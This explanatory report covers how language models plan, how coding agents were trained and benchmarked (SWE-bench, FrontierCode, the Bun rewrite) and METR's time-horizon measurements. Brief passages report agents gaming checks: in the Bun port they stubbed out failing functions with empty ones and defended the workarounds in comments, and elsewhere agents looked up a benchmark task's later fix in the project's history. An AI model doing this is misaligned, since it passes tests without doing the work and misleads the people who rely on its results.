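1. They suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break. The model now tended to end on "habit", and the words before it changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
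2. They suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem. The model wrote a line that ended in "green".
3. They made the same change at other tokens, and it had no effect.

Changing one word's feature at the start of the line altered the middle to suit that word, which should not happen if the model chose its rhyme only at the end. When the team inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan.

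Outsiders couldn't repeat the study because Claude's weights are private. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity over many lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity while it read a new first line. Without this change, one model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

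To test whether the middle of a line leads up to its rhyme, the team deleted the final word and the first line, which contained the word it had to rhyme with. They then asked the model to supply the final word, and the word it produced had the original rhyme more often than chance.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter standard. It counts a model as planning only if the model's internal representation of a future word both causes it to write that word later and shapes the words leading up to it. The simplest test is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Among the Qwen-3 models compared, the smallest always wrote "a", and the one with 14 billion parameters usually got it right. Switching off the larger model's "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The models rarely planned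 several tokens ahead. In couplets, the researchers could steer the larger models to a new rhyme, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) explains how a model can rhyme without selecting the rhyming word early. In the larger models tested, activity at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme. When the researchers replaced it with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the other models hardly ever did, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models used the last word of the first line when they produced the rhyme. In ordinary text, the models' activity predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone.

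There is good evidence that some models prepare a word or phrase before writing it, up to a line of verse ahead. These experiments don't show similar preparation for plans of hundreds of moves, which reasoning models work out largely in their written chain of thought. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the training text always supplies the correct next token even after a bad prediction. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts, may encourage more planning, but their study didn't test this.

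### From puzzles to real work

A model that can write a valid plan may still fail when it has to act. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks described in ordinary language and tested each model in two ways. In the first, the model wrote a complete plan in advance. In the second, it acted as an agent, choosing one move at a time. The agent could check the current state at any time, but an illegal move ended the attempt. Acting should be no harder than writing a plan, because the agent could work out the whole plan first and then carry it out.

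All four models did worse as agents than when they planned in advance. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks in advance, while no agent solved more than 40%. The agents made moves far more often than they checked the state, and most failures came from a move whose conditions weren't met. Models recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was old and small by 2026, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do. The drop between planning in advance and acting as an agent is more informative than the scores because it occurred within each model.

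Working out the starting state can also be difficult. *Plan-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, tests how well models plan from images of physical scenes. On its multi-step planning questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had outscored the planning programs on written puzzles, scored 43.9%. The two tests use different tasks and scoring, but the image test also requires the model to identify correctly what is in the scene.

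A puzzle gives the model the starting state, every legal move, the exact effect of each move and a precise goal. A model asked to fix a shop's sales program gets almost none of this. It has to find the relevant files, run the program to learn what a change does, and notice when an earlier assumption was wrong. The goal may also be incomplete. If the owner hasn't said what the program should print on a day without sales, the model has to look for an answer elsewhere or ask.

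## Coding agents: from answering questions to changing software

Django, a free toolkit for building websites, once let people register usernames that ended in an invisible line break. A user reported the fault, and it later became one of the tasks in SWE-bench, the best-known test of software repair. The text of the task and its solution appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It is an easy task, because the person who reported the fault also explained its cause. An agent's run might go like this:

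1. The model requests a search of the project for "UsernameValidator". The scaffold runs the search and returns the name of one file.
2. The model opens the file. It contains two checks on usernames, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets. Both use a pattern that ends in a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of a text but also the spot just before a final line break.
3. The model writes a three-line script that tries the name "alice" followed by a line break. Both checks accept it, so the agent has reproduced the fault.
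4. The model edits the first check, replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.
5. It runs the script again. The first check now rejects the name, but the second still accepts it.
6. It edits the second check, then runs the script and Django's existing tests. Everything passes, and the model writes its final message.

At step 5, the model found what it had missed because it ran the code. The usual tests for such tasks in 2023 had no equivalent of step 3 or step 5.

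### From web pages to code

WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, was an early system that acted in this way. It was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser, with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. OpenAI first trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser, then used people's preferences between answers, much as it did with InstructGPT. People preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. With this approach, every new set of tools would have needed new demonstrations.

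In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a prompting method that needed no extra training. The prompt contained a few examples that cycled through a short written thought, an action and the action's result. In a text game about household chores, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM completed 71% of the tasks this way, compared with 45% when the examples left out the thoughts. On questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia, ReAct did slightly worse than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, but in a sample of failures, invented facts accounted for 56% of chain of thought's errors and none of ReAct's.

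SWE-bench, released in October 2023, asks models to resolve 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. In the original test, a simple search program picked files that shared words with the report or request, and the model wrote its whole change in a single response. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

In spring 2024 the same Princeton group released SWE-agent, a scaffold that let a language model work in a loop with tools designed for it. The file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, searches returned short lists, and the editing command rejected any edit that left the code with a syntax error. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of SWE-bench with SWE-agent, compared with 1.3% with the search program.

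Most of that gain came from the loop. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% with the search program, 11.0% in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18.0% with the special tools. With the special tools but no check for syntax errors, it solved 15.0%.

### Practice in real projects

GPT-4 Turbo hadn't been trained in SWE-agent's loop. The next step was to train models by reinforcement learning on whole runs, which requires thousands of tasks that a program can check. Leading American companies publish little about how they do this. The most detailed accounts come from Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

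DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its model V3.2 describes how the company made training tasks from GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their projects:

1. It collected millions of fault reports, each with the change that a programmer had made to resolve it, and filtered out the poor ones.
2. An agent installed each project and the other software it needed, so that it would run in an isolated copy.
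3. A program ran the project's tests with and without the programmer's change. DeepSeek kept the task only if the change made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before.

This produced about 24,700 coding tasks in several programming languages. The tests from the third step determine the reward. For the Django fault, a run would earn 1 if the check now rejected names with a line break and all the older tests still passed, and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench grades models the same way and hides the tests from them.

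Some useful work has no ready-made tests. For its Kimi K2 model (July 2025), Moonshot collected over 3,000 real software tools and invented more than 20,000 others. It had language models play the users and the tools and kept the runs that another model judged successful. For coding, it used real tests and built a system that could run over 10,000 isolated copies of projects at once.

The main difficulty in training on long runs is working out which actions deserve credit. A run may contain 60 actions but receives only one reward, at the end. As with R1, training reinforces every token in a successful run equally, even those of a wrong edit that the model later undid, and only averaging over many runs can correct for this.

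The smaller the benefit of a habit, the more runs it takes to detect. Suppose that running the tests before finishing raises the chance of success from 20% to 40%, and that the model does it in half its runs. With n runs of each kind, the uncertainty in the difference (its standard error) is √((0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / n) = 0.63 / √n. The difference of 0.20 is twice the standard error when n is 40, so about 80 runs are enough. If a habit raises the chance only from 20% to 22%, the same calculation gives about 6,600 runs. A model can produce that many answers quickly in mathematics, but in software each run has to wait for programs to install, start and finish their tests.

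Developers have found partial remedies. When training GLM-4.5, the Chinese company Zhipu stopped a run with a reward of zero as soon as the model wrote a tool request in the wrong format. This tied at least one kind of mistake to the step where it happened. Moonshot paused the slowest runs and resumed them in the next round of training, so they didn't delay the rest of the group.

Long runs also fill the context window, which holds 128,000 tokens in V3.2. On a test of difficult web searches, DeepSeek tried several ways of making room once a run had used 80% of the window, such as summarising the record or deleting the oldest three-quarters of the tool results. Deleting all the earlier tool results worked best, raising the score from 51.4% to 67.6%, perhaps because a long record of failed searches is less useful than the space it takes up. DeepSeek also changed how the model's reasoning is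 stored, so that V3.2 keeps its chain of thought between tool calls until the user writes again. Otherwise, it would have to redo its reasoning after each result.

All this takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek put V3.2's post-training at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, compared with roughly 5% for R1. V3.2 solved 73.1% of SWE-bench Verified, a later version of the benchmark, compared with 42.0% for V3 and 49.2% for R1. All three started from the same pretrained model, though V3.2 had some further pretraining. But DeepSeek tested V3 and R1 with a scaffold that followed fixed stages and let V3.2 choose its own steps in a loop, so the whole gain can't be attributed to training.

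### From 2% to 97%, on two test sets

Kaliaperumal collects scores on SWE-bench Verified from October 2024 to July 2026, mixing developers' own results with independent ones. Together with the two early results on the full set, they give this series:

| Date | Model | Test set | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, no loop | Full, 2,294 tasks | 2.0% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent | Full, 2,294 tasks | 12.5% |
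| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified, 500 tasks | 49.0% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Verified, 500 tasks | 72.5% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified, 500 tasks | 76.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified, 500 tasks | 97.0% |

The jump between the second and third rows is partly due to the change of benchmark. Many of the original tasks were unfair because the issue description was too vague or the tests checked for something that wasn't in it. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one, so changing the set could double a score by itself.

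Using the same scaffold and changing only the model, Anthropic measured 22% on the Verified set for Claude 3 Opus, 33% for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49% for the October 2024 version, all within eight months. DeepSWE, an open project from July 2025, isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better. It trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 repair tasks for six days on 64 chips, with no example solutions, and the model's score rose from 23% to 42%.

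Other comparisons hold the model fixed. Kimi K2 solved 51.8% of the Verified tasks when it wrote a single change without running tests, 65.8% as an agent, and 71.6% when it made several attempts and a selection method chose one. Working as an agent still added 14 points, but refinements to the scaffold mattered much less than in 2024, when a good scaffold multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score almost tenfold. By the end of 2025, models could do most of what had required SWE-agent's special tools. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code that gives the model only a command line, which is not far below the 80.9% Anthropic reported with its own set-up.

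Kaliaperumal measures the pace of progress in odds, the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it. A line fitted to 14 results has the odds growing about 5.8-fold a year. The odds were roughly 1 at a score of 49% and 32 at 97%. The last few tasks have a large effect on the odds, since a rise from 95% to 97% increases them from 19 to 32. The benchmark is also least reliable on those tasks.

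### Broken tests and remembered answers

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. Its staff had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They judged 59.4% of the tasks so flawed that even the most capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In one case, the tests called a new function by a name, "get_annotation", that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

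That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every fair task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. A very able model might infer some of the hidden requirements from a project's conventions, but it might also have seen the answers, since the tasks and their solutions are on the internet.

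There is direct evidence that models had seen solutions during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks over up to 15 turns. Given little more than the number of the Django username task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited the new pattern and the lines where it belonged. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them it used details from a later Django version's release notes in its chain of thought. Agents have also found answers during the test itself. In September 2025, researchers at Meta discovered runs in which agents had searched a project's stored history and found the later fix.

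We can't tell from this how many points memorization added, and the two faults distort the scores in opposite directions. Unfair tests held scores down in 2025, when the best models were approaching 84%, so progress that year may have been faster than it looked. Memorization probably contributed to the rise past 84% in 2026. The earlier climb from 49% to about 75% is more trustworthy because plenty of fair tasks were still unsolved.

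OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete repair could pass, the opposite of the fault in the "get_annotation" task.

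### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project adopts, may also reject a change that passes good tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of SWE-bench's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. A change counted as a success only if it passed SWE-bench's tests.

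The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently differ, or become stricter over the years. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. On this scale, models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when tests did. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

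Poor style was one common reason for rejection, but some changes broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported fault. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The sample included only 47 human changes, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening, but that evidence disappeared when it counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

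A programmer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again, but the agents got only one attempt. METR says better instructions might remove many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated how finished the work was, but it provides little evidence about what agents in late 2026 can do.

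Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. A maintainer lists the criteria for judging a change and marks some as "blockers". A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted share of the points. One check runs the agent's new tests on the old, faulty code to confirm that they fail, since tests that pass there don't detect the fault.

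In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The output looks the same on screen, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the file will be missing the rest of that warning. The change failed a mandatory check, so it scored zero. A real reviewer would probably have asked for a small correction and then accepted the change, so the zero is a harsh measure of its usefulness.

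On the 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 then scored 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced the tasks with larger ones, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. It also gave more weight to requirements a user wouldn't think to mention, such as fixing every copy of a bug, as with the second username check in Django.

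| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Some of the drop between versions follows from the scoring rule. The new tasks have 43% more blockers than the originals. If an agent met each blocker 95% of the time, independently, it would pass 60% of tasks with ten blockers but only 49% of tasks with 14. An agent can therefore score near 50% while meeting nearly all the blockers. A language model judges some of the criteria. Cognition keeps the tasks secret, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from auditing them the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench.

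### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner gave Claude a much larger job than any in these benchmarks, which was to rewrite all of Bun in a different programming language, moving it from Zig to Rust. Bun, which Sumner created, runs and packages software written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to make sure that the program releases memory exactly once. Mistakes had regularly caused leaks and crashes. Rust does much of this work automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes completing the move in 11 days, with one engineer in charge.

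Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released. The account therefore comes from an interested party, though the code is public.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and had the decisions written down in a guide. Another document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents started with a fresh context that didn't include the writer's reasoning. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once.

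None of the code worked at first. A reorganisation then exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which served as a list of tasks to divide up. After that, 972 test files failed in the first full run on Bun's test servers, and two days later the number was down to 23.

Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days and usually corrected the instructions instead of the code. Within the first two minutes, agents working in the same copy of the project were running commands that hid or erased one another's unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when told to make everything compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones and wrote long comments defending such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Without supervision, the agents might have kept producing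 empty functions for days.

Bun's tests made the project possible. They are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could be run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the 60,624 tests included nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the Rust version once all the tests passed on every system, after confirming that the agents hadn't skipped any.

The agents wrote 690 million tokens and read about 78 billion, more than 100 for each one written, because an agent's model receives the whole growing record again at every step. Most of the tokens read were text that the system had stored from an earlier step and could process with less computation. The finished code had about 780,000 lines in July, so the agents wrote nearly 900 tokens per line. That is many times what a line contains, so most of the writing must have gone into reasoning, reviews and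 repairs. At public prices, the work would have cost around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year.

That estimate may understate how long engineers would need. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version that the new one must also have. During an 11-day rewrite, the old version has little time to change.

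The port is limited evidence that agents can act over long periods, because no single agent held a plan in its context for all 11 days. The project consisted of thousands of short jobs, connected by a written guide, a list of errors and a person who noticed when the process went wrong. The goal was also unusually clear, since the old program defined the correct behaviour in every case. An agent designing a new product would not have that reference. Still, three years earlier, GPT-4 in AutoGPT's loop had drifted off topic within a single research task, and no scaffold could have made it produce half a million lines of working code.

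The result has held up in use. Anthropic's coding tool has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his copy of the tool and found the number of a Bun version that was not yet public. By July, Sumner had counted 128 old bugs that the new version fixed and 19 new ones that the port had introduced, all since repaired.

One of the 19 came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Zig, the line updated a list of files and checked the result. The agents translated the check into a Rust form that the compiler removes from the version users receive, so the update disappeared too. Web pages under development then stopped refreshing properly in some projects. The reviewing agents and the 1.4 million checks had missed the error.

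## METR's time horizons: how long a task models can finish

Sumner estimated the Bun port at a year's work for three engineers. METR also measures tasks by human working time, but it times skilled people on a large set of tasks instead of relying on one person's guess about one project. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The best models' time horizon rose from about two seconds with GPT-2 in 2019 to about a working week in November 2026.

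### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that decides whether a result is right.
2. It pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, typically with about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length.
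3. An agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on time and tokens.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. METR also publishes the length at which it crosses 80%.

Suppose four people try to repair a program that loses customers' orders. Three succeed, in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and the fourth gives up. The geometric mean of the three successful times is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60, so this counts as a one-hour task. If a model succeeds in four of six runs, its success rate on the task is 67%.

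The curve combines such results from all the tasks. As Nguyen and Fithian write it,

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a − b log₂ t

where t is the task's length in minutes, p is the chance of success, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. A more capable model has a higher a. The number b is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task gets twice as long.

GPT-5 makes a convenient example. In August 2025 METR gave it horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, figures recorded by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero. At 80% the odds are 4, with a logarithm of 1.386. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, so b = 1.386 / 2.45 ≈ 0.565, and a ≈ 4.01. The curve then gives these chances of success:

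| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. This decline is gradual, so a model with a two-hour horizon still fails a fair number of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and completes some that take a full day.

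The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work unattended, as people often assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write in one go what a programmer would build by trial and error.

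On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its time horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on every two-hour task. A second attempt can help with the mixed third, but on the tasks GPT-5 always failed, six attempts were no better than one.

The people METR times have about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A task that takes them two hours might take a programmer who already knows the project far less time, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of that programmer's day.

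Finally, the tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. Similarly, the SWE-bench maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the work that people pay for.

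### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR has used two main versions of its task suite. The first had 170 tasks, and the second, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced in January 2026, has 228. The table shows 50% horizons, with METR's 95% intervals for the newer suite.

| Model | Released | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Interval (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | | |
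| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added May 2026 | | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

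On the first task suite, o1's time horizon was about 40 minutes, between those of GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR later recalculated GPT-5's first figure, which changed it by a minute.

The last two rows are much less certain than the others. In February 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes. In early March, it corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a term in the curve-fitting calculation that discourages extreme curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

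In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR counts 19 tasks in the suite with an estimated length of over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them in at least one run and four reliably. When a model solves most of the longest tasks at least sometimes, there is little data to show at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon spans a factor of more than 12, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 4.3 months, that is about 15 months of progress.

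This makes the exact figure for Opus 4.6 nearly useless, but the ranking of models is more reliable than the intervals suggest. METR calculates an interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve, so the interval mostly reflects how much the estimate would change with a different set of tasks. When two models attempt the same tasks, the choice of tasks affects both similarly, so METR can often tell which is better even when their intervals overlap.

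### Three doubling times

To measure how fast horizons grow, METR plots those of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
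| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days, or 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | up to GPT-6 Astra | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Starting from a 40-hour horizon, growth of 3.3 times a year would give about 130 hours after one year, a little over three working weeks, while growth of ten times a year would give 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

METR changed both the starting date and the tasks between the first two rows of the table. Each change shortened the doubling time, so at least part of the apparent tripling in the speed of progress comes from how METR measured it.

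The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. In January 2026 METR also fitted a line to the whole period since 2019, combining old results for the earliest models with new ones for the rest, and got 196 days. METR rounds this to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. With the same data, starting in 2023 gives 131 days and starting in 2024 gives 89, which would mean growth of about 17 times a year. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slower than that, so it doesn't show a further acceleration during 2026, although it does suggest that the fast growth of the previous two years continued. Epoch AI has tested whether the trend really changed around 2024, using its own index.

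Two models that METR measured on both suites show the effect of the tasks most clearly. With the new tasks, GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The models were released about 29 months apart, so the horizon doubled every 6.2 months on the old suite (4.7 doublings) and every 4.9 months on the new one (5.9 doublings). Because the models were the same, the faster growth came from the new tasks and, to a small degree, from chance and new test software.

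METR had good reasons for changing its tasks. It added 73, removed 15, and rewrote others that were confusing, had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on. It also increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. But it acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and that the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

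At the same time, METR changed the software that runs the tests. On the old tasks, this lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was nearly the same with either software, at 116 and 119 minutes. METR concludes that the software explains only a small part of the change.

Some critics question METR's assumption of exponential growth. METR replies that it tried other curves on the models up to March 2025. A straight line and a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a definite date, both fitted the horizons much worse than an exponential curve. A curve that eventually levels off is harder to rule out because its early part looks exponential. We therefore can't use data from before any slowdown to predict when one will come.

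### The update of November 2026

By June 2026, the old suite could no longer set an upper limit on the best models' abilities. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR judged the model roughly in line with the trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic, but said it would need more hard tasks to establish a limit by testing alone. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task, it focused on the wrong measures of success.

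Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced the new tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published on 20 November. They tested public models on work relevant to AI research, so the results leave out any stronger models that companies keep to themselves. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and models did less well on other new tasks that were more open-ended, some of which required judgement.

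OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Both figures are from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. "About a working week" is imprecise, but it is good enough to check the older trends against.

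Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. If the original seven-month trend had continued, the best models a year later would have reached about 17 or 18 hours. A 40-hour working week is 2.9 doublings above Opus 4.5, so the horizon doubled at least once every 4.1 months over that year. The tasks changed between the two measurements, and the starting figure alone could be wrong by a factor of two. This is still useful evidence that growth has been faster than the original trend, because it comes from models that did not exist when METR calculated the 4.3-month figure.

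Cotra's forecasts show how hard the pace was to judge. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that guess much too conservative and expected over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon, a working week, falls between the two guesses.

### How well METR knows the task lengths

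METR's time horizons depend on estimates of how long each task takes a human, and these are least reliable for the long tasks that now matter most. For 29% of the tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Long tasks are hard to time because paying several professionals to spend days on each one is expensive, and some of them will fail.

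METR treats each task's length as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%.

A consistent error would matter more. If it were as large as the typical difference in speed between two people, it would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One likely source of such an error is that METR drops failed attempts. In the order-repair example, the average left out the fourth person, who gave up, though a successful repair would probably have taken that person more than an hour. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

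METR suspects that its times are too long, for a different reason. People who know a project would finish sooner than METR's newcomers. Both points can be right, since they compare the measured times with those of different groups. A figure such as twelve hours means little without knowing which group it describes.

The doubling time is much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, so the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same.

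An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the doubling time. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should. The time horizon rose from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in about 35 months, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If the correct times for the longest tasks were twice those listed, there would be 8.7 doublings, or one every 4.0 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

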